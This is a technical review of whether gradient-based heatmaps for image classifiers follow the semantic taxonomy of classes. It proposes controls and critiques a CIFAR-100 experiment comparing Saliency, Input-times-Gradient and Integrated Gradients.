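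For a comparison between classes, the random network can be used to check whether the order of the classes disappears, rather than whether the husky map changes. Once random vectors have replaced all the class weights w_c, no pair of classes is expected to be more similar than any other, so heatmap distances should on average be unrelated to the taxonomy, whatever the method. Binder and colleagues' objections are much weaker here, because any structure that J retains is common to all classes, and pure noise wouldn't have produced a class order in the trained network. The control needs several random draws, because a single draw makes some pairs of classes similar by chance, and those pairs then tend to be similar in every photograph.

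The reverse experiment keeps the trained class weights and randomises every layer below them. If J consisted of independent random numbers and there were many more pixels than features, the cosine between two classes' gradients would be almost the same as the cosine between their weights, though a real random network only approximates this. If the class order is as strong with random lower layers as with trained ones, it comes from the class weights alone, and the heatmaps add nothing to a direct comparison of the weights.

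Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, doubt that anyone can reliably predict how a map should respond to artificially randomised weights, so they compare checkpoints from ordinary training. The same comparison works for class order. Filus and Żarski found that the agreement between class weights and WordNet rose rapidly early in training, so a class order in the heatmaps that reflects learning should also strengthen during that period. If the order is present before training begins, something other than learning is producing it.

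### Maps dominated by the picture

Adebayo and colleagues tested how much of an Input-times-Gradient or Integrated Gradients map can come from the picture alone by multiplying a fixed picture by random numbers instead of the gradient. They conclude that the picture's structure dominates the product, especially when the picture is mostly black.

Multiplying by the input can make the heatmaps of two classes look rather similar even when their gradients are unrelated. Suppose a white drawing covers a fifth of a black picture, and we multiply the picture by two independent sets of normally distributed random numbers, which stand in for the gradients of two classes. The two products have an expected correlation of 0 if we keep the signs, but about 0.58 if we take absolute values, because both maps are zero on the same four fifths of the picture.

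When all the maps come from one photograph, the picture contained in them mostly hides semantic correspondence, because it makes the maps for every pair of classes look alike and shrinks the differences between pairs. It can also create false correspondence when the maps come from different photographs. For example, if the average map for *husky* is taken over husky pictures and the average map for *wolf* over wolf pictures, the maps will look alike because the animals do. Brust and Denzler found a weak correlation between visual and semantic similarity, which suggests that even the bare pictures would follow the taxonomy to some extent.

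The control applies the same distance measure to the photograph itself, preprocessed like the network's input and used in place of a heatmap. For signed maps, a better control is the photograph multiplied by a different set of random numbers for each class.

Saliency doesn't multiply by the pixel values, but it can still trace the picture's edges. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this for a network that slides one small filter across the picture, then applies a ReLU and sums the results. In a simpler version, a row of six pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The filter's outputs are 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, and the ReLU switches off only the negative one, if its slope at exactly zero is counted as 1, as Adebayo and colleagues do. Leaving out the two end pixels, the gradient of the sum is then 0, 1, −1, 0, so only the two pixels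 where the brightness changes have nonzero scores.

If the husky logit is twice this sum and the flute logit is minus the sum, their Saliency maps are the same edge map after rescaling. The filter's weights and the picture's edges don't depend on the class, so the output of an ordinary edge detector is worth including as a second control, particularly for Saliency.

### Noise and small changes to the picture

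Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, added a little random noise to 1,735 ImageNet pictures and compared the gradient maps before and after. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately chosen pixel changes. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks can't have been much above 0.03, which means the noise changed nearly the whole ranking of pixels in their maps.

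This fits a finding by Balduzzi and colleagues (2017), cited by Binder and colleagues, that the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. Binder and colleagues add that the problem also affects Input-times-Gradient and, to a lesser degree, Integrated Gradients, which smooths out some of the noise by averaging gradients along the path.

Irregular heatmaps from ordinary networks can still show semantic correspondence, because the irregularity is in J, which is the same for all classes on a given picture. The husky and wolf maps can have the same speckle pattern, as in this invented example with four pixels.

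| Picture | Husky gradient | Wolf gradient | Flute gradient | Cosine, husky and wolf | Cosine, husky and flute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 1, −2) | (2, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| With noise | (1, 2, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |

The cosine similarity between the two husky gradients is 0, so neither can be trusted to show which pixels matter. But the order of the classes is the same in both rows. A study of class similarity therefore has to check the stability of both the maps and the class order.

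Noise does more damage when it is independent for each class. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the picture, adds this kind of noise if the software draws new copies for each class. Suppose the husky map has a true correlation of 0.8 with the wolf map and 0.2 with the flute map, and noise makes up nine tenths of the variance in every map. The measured correlations are then about 0.08 and 0.02. In a picture with 1,024 pixels, chance moves a correlation by about 0.03, so a single photograph could easily show the wrong order. Using the same noisy copies for every class removes most of the problem.

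The usual control is to compute the same class's map twice and treat the distance between the two as a noise floor. But Saliency, Input-times-Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline give practically the same map each time, so the floor is zero unless the second run uses a slightly altered picture. Comparing real maps with random ones sets too low a threshold for similarity to replace this control. Over 50 ImageNet pictures, Adebayo and colleagues found that the average rank correlation between random maps and each of the three methods' maps was within 0.001 of zero, so almost any structure that two maps share would exceed this threshold.

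Daroya and colleagues alter pictures as a camera or user might, for example by mirroring them or changing their brightness and contrast. Their measure, COSE, gives a method a higher score if its map stays the same when the prediction does, after undoing any mirroring or rotation, and if the map changes when the prediction changes. Random speckle fails the first requirement and a fixed edge map fails the second, so COSE avoids the weakness that Binder and colleagues found in the randomisation test.

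In tests by Daroya and colleagues across five datasets and several networks, Integrated Gradients averaged 61%, compared with 65% for Grad-CAM and 58% for SmoothGrad. In some cases, the network mattered more than the method. Depending on the dataset, Integrated Gradients scored between 46% and 60% on ResNet50 and between 60% and 68% on a vision transformer. The tests didn't include Saliency or Input-times-Gradient.

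Someone can also choose small changes to a photograph deliberately. Adebayo and colleagues cite an attack of this kind on saliency methods, by Ghorbani and colleagues (2017), as evidence that heatmaps can be manipulated. An attacker could presumably search for a version of a photograph on which the husky, wolf and flute maps fall in the expected order. Honest researchers face a milder form of this problem when they pick photographs for a figure after seeing the maps. Choosing the photographs in advance and repeating the comparison on mirrored or slightly brightened copies guards against both problems.

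### Smoothing, steps and baselines

Smoothing can make maps more alike even when they come from different networks. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradients from the adversarially trained version. Averaging over more noisy copies, to a maximum of 800, raised the SSIM between the two by a factor of up to about 1.4. The SSIM also rose when they averaged Integrated Gradients over more trials and compared it with Input-times-Gradient from the adversarially trained network.

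Bansal and colleagues regard the added similarity as misleading because the two networks are different classifiers. But both networks classified all of these pictures correctly, so smoothing may instead have removed noise and uncovered evidence that they both use. The same ambiguity would affect husky and wolf. If their maps become similar only after heavy smoothing, they may share evidence, or the similarity may arise only because blurred maps of one photograph tend to look alike. Comparing the gain in similarity for husky and wolf with the gain for husky and flute helps distinguish these explanations, because blurring alone should increase similarity for both pairs.

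For Integrated Gradients, the number of steps seems to matter less. In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) varied it from 8 to 128 on ImageNet networks and measured the insertion score, which is based on how quickly the network becomes confident as pixels are revealed in the order of the heatmap. On Inception V3 the score was 0.129 with 32 steps, 0.133 with 64 and 0.135 with 128, and they consider the gain per step marginal beyond about 32. But the insertion score concerns only the explained class, and two different maps can get the same score. Studies that compare classes should therefore check directly whether the class order changes when the number of steps doubles.

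Singhi and Kumari also measured how much JPEG compression of the picture changed Integrated Gradients maps, using the mean squared difference between the maps before and after. Maps from a variant of the method changed far less than those from the original. But mean squared difference depends on scale, so part of the variant's advantage may come from having smaller scores.

The baseline can make the maps of related classes misleadingly similar. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero for every class. If black facial markings distinguish a husky from a wolf, that evidence disappears from both maps, and the maps become more alike than the evidence behind them. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* found that a constant shift of the pixel values can have a similar effect, because it changes which pixels count as zero. Repeating the comparison with a white baseline and an average image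 would expose both problems. Input-times-Gradient has no baseline setting, so the equivalent is to retrain or convert the network for a different pixel scale.

### Feature leakage

A gradient can also highlight places where a feature could have been but isn't, which researchers call feature leakage. Suppose a network detects a mark that may appear in either of two positions, and its logit is x_1 + x_2. If the mark is only in the first position, the input values are (1, 0), but the gradient is (1, 1), so Saliency highlights the empty position as strongly as the mark. Input-times-Gradient gives the correct map (1, 0) here, but if the second position contained a grey object with a value of 0.5, that object would get half the mark's score.

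Viviano, Simpson and colleagues observed something similar in trained networks in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). Their artificial pictures contained one or two crosses, which determined the class, and a small box whose position matched the class during training but was misleading at test time. They trained some networks on pictures with everything except the crosses scrambled, so the box was never intact in training. These networks classified the test pictures well, but their Integrated Gradients maps still highlighted the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned from one part of a picture also respond to similar shapes elsewhere.

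Leakage could make the maps for related classes more alike than the evidence in the picture warrants. If *husky* and *wolf* share a fur filter, both maps will highlight a woollen rug. Comparing the maps on photographs that contain neither class, such as a teapot on a plain table, shows how large this effect is. If the husky and wolf maps are as similar on the teapot as on a real husky, the similarity reflects what the two classes have in common in general and little of the evidence in a particular photograph.

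### Known faults that the maps should reveal

Deliberately faulty networks provide a partial ground truth for heatmaps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. All three methods revealed this fault. Compared with an ideal map that marked only the background, their maps had an average SSIM of 0.62 for Saliency, 0.69 for Input-times-Gradient and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, while random maps scored nearly zero.

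The maps were less successful with wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and compared the maps of mislabelled pictures with those from a network that had seen the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 across the methods they tested. However, the network's training accuracy was only 93.2%. If that figure measures agreement with the labels it was given, the network may have learned as few as a third of the wrong ones, and similar maps would be accurate for the pictures whose wrong labels it had not learned.

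They also asked 54 people to use heatmaps to rate a dog-breed classifier's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was 3 both for a normal network and for one that relied on backgrounds. With Saliency, it was 4 for the normal network and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. People may therefore miss a fault even when a map contains evidence of it.

Viviano and colleagues found an even looser connection between maps and behaviour in chest X-rays. They trained networks on data in which the camera's view was correlated with pneumonia, then reversed the correlation for testing. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.20, meaning it scored a sick patient above a healthy one only 20% of the time. A training method that discourages reliance on areas outside the doctors' markings raised the AUC to 0.68, but the overlap between the Integrated Gradients maps and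 those markings fell from 0.05 to 0.02. They point out that the cause of such a fault may not have a location in the picture.

Shared backgrounds are the most likely cause of a false match between map similarity and semantic similarity. Huskies and wolves both often appear in snow, and flutes rarely do. A network that relies on snow to recognize both animals would produce similar husky and wolf maps. This similarity would agree with the taxonomy but would come from the snow. Measuring how much of each map falls outside the animal would reveal this.

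A planted background can also test whether a method can detect a relation between classes. One could paste the same artificial background behind the training pictures of two unrelated classes, such as husky and flute, and check that the network has learned to use it for both. On a test picture with that background, the maps for the two classes should become more similar. If they don't, the method would probably also miss a natural relation, so a negative result for husky and wolf would mean little.

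### The controls and what would count against a claim

Shuffling the taxonomy tests whether a correlation with class distance could be due to chance. One keeps the tree but reassigns the class names at random, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. This is better than a standard significance test because the 4,950 pairs formed by 100 classes aren't independent. If the husky maps are unusual, for example, that affects all 99 pairs that include husky.

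A stricter version shuffles names only within the animals and within the objects. If the real taxonomy does no better than these restricted shuffles, the heatmaps may separate animals from objects, but there is no evidence they place huskies closer to wolves than to cats. Neither version can distinguish similar meaning from similar appearance, which requires also comparing the heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity.

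Retraining the network with different random seeds shows whether a result comes from the method or from one particular network. In Viviano and colleagues' X-ray data for enlarged hearts, with no misleading correlation, the overlap between Integrated Gradients maps and the marked region averaged 0.42 over ten ordinary networks, with a standard deviation of 0.03. For networks trained to rely less on areas outside that region, the average was 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.24. With that much variation, a study of only one such network could reach a very different conclusion depending on the seed. Unusual training methods may therefore need more seeds than ordinary ones. Testing a single network on thousands of pictures doesn't show how much results vary between networks.

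To test whether one method follows the taxonomy better than another, one should apply each control to the difference between the two methods. With five seeds, for example, one would calculate the advantage of Integrated Gradients over Saliency for each network and check whether it has the same sign in all five.

| Control | Result that would undermine a claim of semantic correspondence |
|---|---|
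| Replace the class weights with random ones, in several draws | Heatmap distances still follow the taxonomy on average |
| Shuffle the class names in the taxonomy | The real taxonomy fits no better than many of the shuffled ones |
| Compute each class's map twice, on slightly altered copies of the picture | The order of the classes changes from one copy to the other |
| Use the bare picture, or its edges, as a rival heatmap | The rival is as close to the husky map as the wolf map is |
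| Retrain with several seeds | The correlation disappears or changes sign in some of the networks |
| Change the baseline, the number of steps and the smoothing | The correlation appears only with one particular setting |
| Use photographs that contain neither class | The husky and wolf maps are just as similar there, so the similarity isn't specific to evidence in the picture |
| Measure how much of each map falls on the background | The husky and wolf maps agree mainly outside the animal |

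## The CIFAR-100 experiment on the three methods

Perotti and colleagues presented their comparison of the three methods at a conference on explainable AI in Lisbon in July 2023. It appears to be the only published experiment that tests whether each of the three methods' heatmaps differ more for classes that are further apart in meaning. Saliency maps did not show this pattern in any of the four networks tested. Input-times-Gradient and Integrated Gradients showed it, most clearly in a network that had learned the taxonomy from its training labels.

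### Labels that contain the taxonomy

Perotti and colleagues mix each picture's one-hot label with a list of numbers for how similar its class is to every class:

augmented label = β × one-hot label + (1 − β) × similarities

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary label, and lower values shift weight from the correct class to related classes. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the method works with any standard network.

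In the taxonomy, the similarity of two classes is the number of levels at which they share a group, out of five levels that run from the class itself up to the two halves just below the root. Maple has a similarity of 5 to itself, 4 to oak and 0 to every class in the other half. This count is the inner product of two vectors that record each class's groups. The same calculation works for any vectors, including GloVe word vectors, so the method doesn't require a taxonomy.

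Similarities as large as 5 would swamp the 1 in the one-hot label, and the published formula has no step to prevent this. Three of the four researchers describe one in a follow-up, *LLM-Generated Class Descriptions for Semantically Meaningful Image Classification* (Bertolotto, Panisson and Perotti, 2024). They first normalise each class's similarities and then add the weighted one-hot label. If the normalised similarities add up to 1 and all groups at a level are equally large, the label for a maple picture with β = 0.4 looks like this:

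| Distance from maple | Shared levels | Number of classes | Weight of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maple itself) | 5 | 1 | 43.2% |
| 1 (such as oak) | 4 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 7.5 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 12.5 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The fractions arise because 20 groups don't divide evenly into 8. Without normalisation, maple would get only 6.0% of the total weight and each of the other trees 4.2%, so the same β would produce a very different label.

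Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the label. A network that fitted these labels perfectly would therefore give maple 43%, each other tree 2.6%, and every class in the other half 0%.

### Four networks with similar accuracy

Perotti and colleagues compared heatmaps from four networks whose architectures they kept as similar as possible. The baseline, XENT, is a Wide ResNet (a common image network) trained on one-hot labels with cross-entropy. HT-AL uses augmented labels from the taxonomy with β = 0.4, and WE-AL uses ones from GloVe with β = 0.7.

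The fourth network, HAF, uses the taxonomy without augmented labels. Garg, Sani and Anand introduced it in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022). It has one classifier for each level of the taxonomy, all using the same features. The classifier for groups such as *trees* is trained to match the finer predictions for maple, oak and the others, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, as the loss. Further constraints align the features of each subclass with those of its group. In Perotti and colleagues' runs, HAF took three to four times as long to train as the other networks.

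| Network | Wrong first choice | Mistake severity | Average distance of the top 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XENT | 22.5% | 2.36 | 3.18 |
| HAF | 22.4% | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| HT-AL | 22.7% | 2.22 | 2.19 |
| WE-AL | 22.2% | 2.31 | 2.84 |

Mistake severity is the average distance in the taxonomy between the correct class and the network's choice, counting only wrong choices. Random mistakes would have a severity of about 4.1 if the groups at each level were equally large. The ordinary network's mistakes were already much milder than random ones, and taxonomy labels reduced their severity by only another 0.15 levels.

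The last column gives the average distance between the correct class and the 20 highest-scoring classes. It matters more for heatmaps, because 99 of the 100 maps for each picture explain a class that the network didn't rank first. With equal groups, the lowest possible value is about 2.1, and a random order would give about 4.1. HT-AL comes close to the minimum. XENT is about halfway between the minimum and the random value, so even ordinary training produced scores that partly follow the taxonomy, and that network's heatmaps had some class structure to reflect.

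The taxonomy labels reduced accuracy, with HT-AL leaving the correct class out of its top five on 7.4% of pictures, compared with 6.2% for XENT. Perotti and colleagues also tried two versions of an older soft label from Bertinetto and colleagues (2020), which uses a different formula to spread weight over the taxonomy. These networks had error rates of 26.7% and 32.6% and weren't in the heatmap test.

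### 48 million distances

Perotti and colleagues used three methods and four networks to compute heatmaps for all 100 classes on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test pictures, 12 million heatmaps in total. They compared each heatmap with the correct class's heatmap for the same picture, network and method, using four metrics (mean absolute difference, deletion curve distance, Spearman distance and progressive binarisation). This gave 48 million distances, one in a hundred of which is zero by definition because it compares the correct class's heatmap with itself.

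They then grouped the distances twice, by the original taxonomy and by the extended one, and described the result as nearly 100 million data points. But the second grouping reuses the same distances, so it adds no new observations.

The reference map is the one for the correct class, even when the network misclassified the picture. Each network misclassified about 2,200 pictures, and for these the reference map explains a class that the network ranked below another. The paper doesn't report separate results for correctly and wrongly classified pictures. Such results would show whether this matters.

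For each network, the paper plots only seven of the 24 possible combinations of three methods, four metrics and two taxonomies. One figure compares all three methods, but only with progressive binarisation and the original taxonomy. The other shows all four metrics, but only for Integrated Gradients on the extended taxonomy. Saliency therefore appears with only one metric and with the original taxonomy, which distinguishes only near classes from far ones.

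### Near classes and far classes

Violin plots show the results, drawing each distribution as a shape that is widest at the most common values. Each plot in the first figure has one violin for the distances to near classes (taxonomy distance 1) and one for the distances to far classes (taxonomy distance 2). If heatmaps follow the taxonomy, the violin for far classes should sit higher.

| Network | Integrated Gradients and Input-times-Gradient | Saliency |
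|---|---|---|
| XENT | some difference between near and far | no difference |
| HAF | almost no difference | no difference |
| HT-AL | clearest difference | no difference |
| WE-AL | visible difference | no difference |

For XENT, Perotti and colleagues report a "non-null baseline", which they attribute to the visual similarity of pictures from related classes. They presumably mean that near and far violins already differed somewhat after ordinary training. This result is the most relevant to most heatmap users, who work with networks trained on one-hot labels, but it is also the most vaguely described. They don't indicate whether Integrated Gradients or Input-times-Gradient did better.

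For HT-AL, the same taxonomy supplied the training labels and the standard for judging the heatmaps. Its result therefore shows that information put into the labels can reach the heatmaps. This is a weaker finding than showing that heatmaps reveal a relation the network discovered in the images. WE-AL is a fairer test because its labels came from word vectors, while the taxonomy was still the standard for judging the heatmaps. Its violin plots also separated, but less clearly than HT-AL's.

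HAF's near and far violins were almost identical, although it also learned from the taxonomy. Perotti and colleagues measured how tightly pictures from the same group cluster in each network's features, using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter, better separated clusters. For the 20 original groups, HAF scored 0.16, HT-AL 0.11 and XENT 0.08. So HAF had the best clusters of related classes by this measure, but its heatmaps didn't reflect them.

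Perotti and colleagues don't explain why. Clustering describes how the features of different pictures relate, while a comparison of heatmaps keeps the picture fixed and changes only the class weights, so good clusters don't guarantee similar heatmaps. Still, HAF also ranked related classes higher than XENT did, which suggests that its class scores were related to some degree too. Comparing the last-layer weights of all four networks would show whether the relation is missing from HAF's weights or disappears between the weights and the violin plots.

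### The jump at distance 5

The extended taxonomy gives a finer test because its distances run from 1 to 5. Perotti and colleagues again found that Integrated Gradients maps followed the taxonomy for HT-AL and not for HAF. But maps for classes at distance 5 were much further from the correct class's map than all the others, while those at distances 1 to 4 showed only minor differences. They call this curious and connect it with two large blocks in a plot of feature similarities.

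They point to the second panel of that plot, which is captioned HAF, but elsewhere they attribute the two blocks to HT-AL. The silhouette scores for the two halves of the taxonomy support HT-AL, which scored 0.31, compared with 0.14 for HAF and 0.04 for XENT.

The labels probably explain this. In the maple example, the weights fall gradually from 2.6% at distance 1 to 0.6% at distance 4, but are exactly zero at distance 5. The best logit gap between maple and another class is the logarithm of the ratio of their weights, which is 2.8 at distance 1 and 4.2 at distance 4. At distance 5 the gap has no limit, because lowering the logit of a zero-weight class always reduces the loss. HT-AL therefore learns the division between the two halves much more strongly than any finer one.

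This also changes the meaning of the first figure. The original taxonomy puts 95 classes in the far group, and with equal halves, 50 of them are at distance 5 in the extended one. If the heatmap distance were 0.30 for every class in the correct half and 0.60 for every class in the other, the near average would be 0.30 and the far average 0.46. Near and far classes would look well separated, even though the maps within the correct half had no order. The HT-AL result may mostly reflect this difference between halves. It would then show that a maple's map differs from a rocket's, assuming those two are in different halves, but it would be little evidence on whether the maple's map is closer to an oak's than to a flower's.

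A simple check would be to repeat the near and far comparison without the classes at distance 5. Another would be to compare heatmaps from networks trained with different values of β. If the semantic part of the label causes the order in the heatmaps, the order should weaken as β rises. Perotti and colleagues report error rates for five HT-AL networks, with β from 0.30 to 0.50, and ten WE-AL networks, with β from 0.30 to 0.75, but they compared heatmaps for only one value of β for each type of network.

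### Does the lost sign explain Saliency's failure?

Input-times-Gradient and Saliency start from the same gradient, computed on the same photograph for the same class. A noisy gradient, or evidence that has levelled off, would affect both methods, so neither can fully explain why only Saliency failed. The methods differ in just two steps. Saliency takes the gradient's absolute values by default in Captum, the software library used in the experiment, and only Input-times-Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values.

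The absolute value would account for the result particularly well if HT-AL relies on one strong feature for the division between the two halves. Suppose three pixels have these gradients:

- maple: (3, 1, 0)
- oak: (3, 0, 1)
- rocket: (−3, 0, 1)

The first pixel stands for the division between the halves, and the other two for evidence specific to each class. With signs, the cosine with maple is 0.9 for oak and −0.9 for rocket. Without signs, it is 0.9 for both, so oak no longer ranks closer to maple than rocket does. A class in maple's half with a gradient of (3, 0, −1) would also have a cosine of 0.9 with maple. The example reproduces both the failure of Saliency and the jump at distance 5 in signed maps. But it is invented, and it fits HT-AL better than XENT, whose features showed no such division.

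There are also reasons for doubt. If the evidence that separates near from far classes lies in pixels with large values, multiplying by the input could by itself bring out the order. The metric may also contribute, because progressive binarisation takes its thresholds from the correct class's map, and in a signed map some of these may be negative. A mask with a negative threshold includes every pixel that has no evidence either way, which can't happen with Saliency.

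Two further runs would separate the sign from the multiplication.

| | Sign kept | Sign dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | missing run: Saliency with `abs=False` | Saliency: no order |
| Gradient times input | Input-times-Gradient: some order | missing run: absolute Input-times-Gradient |

The more important of the two runs is Saliency with `abs=False`, on the same networks and pictures. If Saliency failed because it discards the sign, the signed maps should separate near from far classes, and absolute Input-times-Gradient should not. If it failed because it doesn't multiply by the input, absolute Input-times-Gradient should separate them, and signed Saliency should not. If both runs separate the classes, either keeping the sign or multiplying by the input is enough. If neither does, both steps are needed. Neither run requires training, and the absolute Input-times-Gradient run can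 reuse the existing maps.

This explanation assumes that Perotti and colleagues kept Captum's default. They name the library but report no settings, so the lost sign is an inference from how Captum works. If they set `abs=False`, Saliency kept its signs and still failed, and the explanation is wrong. The place to check is their published code, in a repository called *semantic-encodings*.

The code should also show whether the heatmaps explain logits or probabilities, which is unclear from the paper. Logits are more likely, because Captum works with PyTorch. PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function takes logits, so networks trained with it usually have no softmax at the end. If the heatmaps explain probabilities, differences in scale between them are a serious problem. A network that matched the HT-AL label for maple would give oak a probability about 17 times smaller than maple's. Oak's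 map would be faint for that reason alone, which would distort every metric except Spearman distance.

For Integrated Gradients, the baseline and the number of steps are also unknown. Because of completeness, HT-AL's very low logits for classes in the other half would also give the maps for those classes large negative totals. This could produce part of the jump in mean absolute difference at distance 5, regardless of how the scores are arranged. The Spearman distance at each taxonomy distance would help rule this out, but Perotti and colleagues describe the jump without distinguishing between the metrics.

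### How strong the evidence is

Perotti and colleagues report no averages, effect sizes or statistical tests for the heatmap distances, so readers have to judge from the violin plots whether a difference exists and how large it is. Perotti and colleagues describe their goal as "higher/wider violins" for far classes, but only a higher violin means the maps differ more. A wider one may reflect the variety of the 95 far classes.

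A standard significance test wouldn't help much, because each combination of method, network and metric has 40,000 distances to near classes and 950,000 to far ones, and with so many values even a negligible difference would count as significant. It would be more useful to calculate, from the existing distances, how often a near class's map is closer to the correct class's map than a far class's map is. Each picture has 4 × 95 = 380 such pairs. The share would be 50% if the maps were unrelated to the taxonomy and 100% if they matched it perfectly.

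The total of 48 million is only large enough for one trained network of each type. Perotti and colleagues trained each type with several random seeds, but they used these to measure how error rates and clustering vary. Top-1 error varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points if their error bars show standard deviations. But networks with nearly the same predictions can have quite different gradients, so it is unclear whether the difference between HAF and XENT, for example, would persist if the networks were retrained.

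The original taxonomy is also a crude measure of semantic similarity. It groups *wolf* with *bear*, *leopard*, *lion* and *tiger* as large carnivores but puts *fox* among the medium-sized mammals, so *fox* counts as far from *wolf*, just as *rocket* does. *Rocket* counts as near to *lawn-mower* because both are in the second of two vehicle groups. A method would therefore score worse if its wolf and fox maps were similar, or if its rocket and lawn-mower maps were very different. At least in the published plots, the evidence for Saliency's failure comes only from this taxonomy, which may explain some of the missing order, although the other two methods still showed a difference under the same taxonomy.

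Perotti and colleagues contradict themselves when explaining their plots. In their example, which uses a picture of a husky, they put *dog* at distance 1 and *flute* at distance 2, but then write that the comparison between the husky and dog maps belongs in the distance-2 violin rather than the distance-1 violin. This is probably a writing error, since the rest of their discussion treats distance 2 as the far group. The example can't have affected the data because CIFAR-100 has no class for huskies, dogs or flutes.

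The experiment lacks a control for the softness of the labels. HT-AL's labels differ from XENT's because they contain the taxonomy and also because they give the correct class only about 43% of the weight. Training a network on labels that spread the other 57% evenly over all classes would show how much softness alone changes the heatmaps. A second control could use taxonomy labels with the class names shuffled. If the maps followed the shuffled taxonomy, this would be good evidence that the labels cause the order, but it would also show that the order needn't have anything to do with meaning.

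Finally, the experiment covers one set of images and essentially one architecture. CIFAR-100 images are 32 by 32 pixels and usually show a single object that fills much of the frame, so maps for different classes have little room to highlight different objects. Details that distinguish a wolf from a fox may cover only a few pixels. Results on large photographs could be better or worse. Perotti and colleagues name ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, as the next step.

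### The follow-up without heatmaps

Bertolotto and colleagues took that step in 2024, but they measured error rates, mistake severity and feature clustering rather than comparing heatmaps. Their datasets were CIFAR-100, iNaturalist19 (1,010 species) and tieredImageNet (608 ImageNet classes). They used EfficientNet-B0 instead of the Wide ResNet of 2023, and trained 75 networks, with five random seeds for each combination of five kinds of label and three datasets.

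To create the new labels, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, to write seven short sentences about each class, focusing on what it looks like. A second model turned each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, which they compressed to 100 numbers for CIFAR-100 and 300 for the other datasets. They then trained the image network to output the list for the correct class, using a loss based on the cosine between the network's output and that list.

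They also retrained the taxonomy labels of 2023, which makes the follow-up a partial replication of the earlier study's results on mistakes.

| Dataset | Severity, one-hot labels | Severity, taxonomy labels | Severity, written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.44 | 2.28 | 2.32 |
| iNaturalist19 | 2.21 | 2.10 | 1.88 |
| tieredImageNet | 4.92 | 4.91 | 4.90 |

On the first two datasets, taxonomy labels led to milder mistakes and slightly fewer errors than one-hot labels. On tieredImageNet, the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. On iNaturalist19, written descriptions led to mistakes of low severity but more errors, 39.8% compared with 33.5% for one-hot labels. Many of the additional errors may be confusions between closely related classes, which lower the average severity without improving the network.

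The severity of a model's mistakes may not reliably predict how well its heatmaps follow the taxonomy. In the 2023 experiment, HAF made milder mistakes than XENT, but its heatmaps had less order. These results are therefore only weak evidence that the HT-AL finding carries over to some datasets and not to others.

Testing the description-trained networks would also require a different target. These networks output the 100 or 300 numbers of a description, so they have no *husky* logit to differentiate. The natural substitute is the cosine between the network's output and the stored description of a husky. The heatmaps for *husky* and *wolf* would then show how the pixels affect the picture's match with each description. Classes with similar descriptions would tend to get similar heatmaps by construction, much as classes with similar weights do in an ordinary network.

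Nobody, including the original group, seems to have published a replication of the heatmap comparison. Bertolotto and colleagues plan future work on the wording of the descriptions and on resistance to deliberately altered pictures, but their plans don't include a replication.

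## Tests of whether a heatmap changes with the class

Several experiments keep the image fixed and change the target class without considering how similar the classes are in meaning. They can't establish that heatmaps reflect semantic similarity, but they could rule it out, because a method that produces the same heatmap for every class can't reflect how similar the classes are. None of them rules it out for the three gradient methods. Their results differ on which method responds most to the class, and some rank Integrated Gradients below plain gradients, whereas on CIFAR-100 it did better than Saliency.

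### The most and the least likely class

Rebuffi and colleagues correlated the maps for the classes that the network rated most and least likely. For one photograph, whose correct label is *fence*, these classes were *Cardigan Welsh corgi* and *black widow spider*. They argue that because the picture contains no spider, the spider map should be uninformative and its correlation with the corgi map should be close to zero.

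Like guided backpropagation, excitation backpropagation, which passes the signal back only through positive weights, had a Spearman correlation close to 1 at every VGG16 layer tested. A contrastive version, which subtracts a map for "not this class", had the correlation closest to zero.

For gradients, the result depends on how a method combines the channels, and an inner layer can have hundreds of them. Saliency keeps the largest absolute value at each location, while other methods add up the channels' signed values. Suppose there are three locations with two channels each, and any change that raises the top class's score lowers the bottom class's score by half as much.

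| Location | Gradient, top class | Gradient, bottom class | Sums | Largest absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, −0.5) | 3 and −1.5 | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 1 and −0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The summed maps have a correlation of −1 and the absolute maps have a correlation of 1, although both come from the same gradients. The −1 is consistent with the negative correlations that Rebuffi and colleagues found for methods that sum over channels. They describe the sum as a vote among the channels, and they think the network has learned to treat evidence for the top class as evidence against the bottom class.

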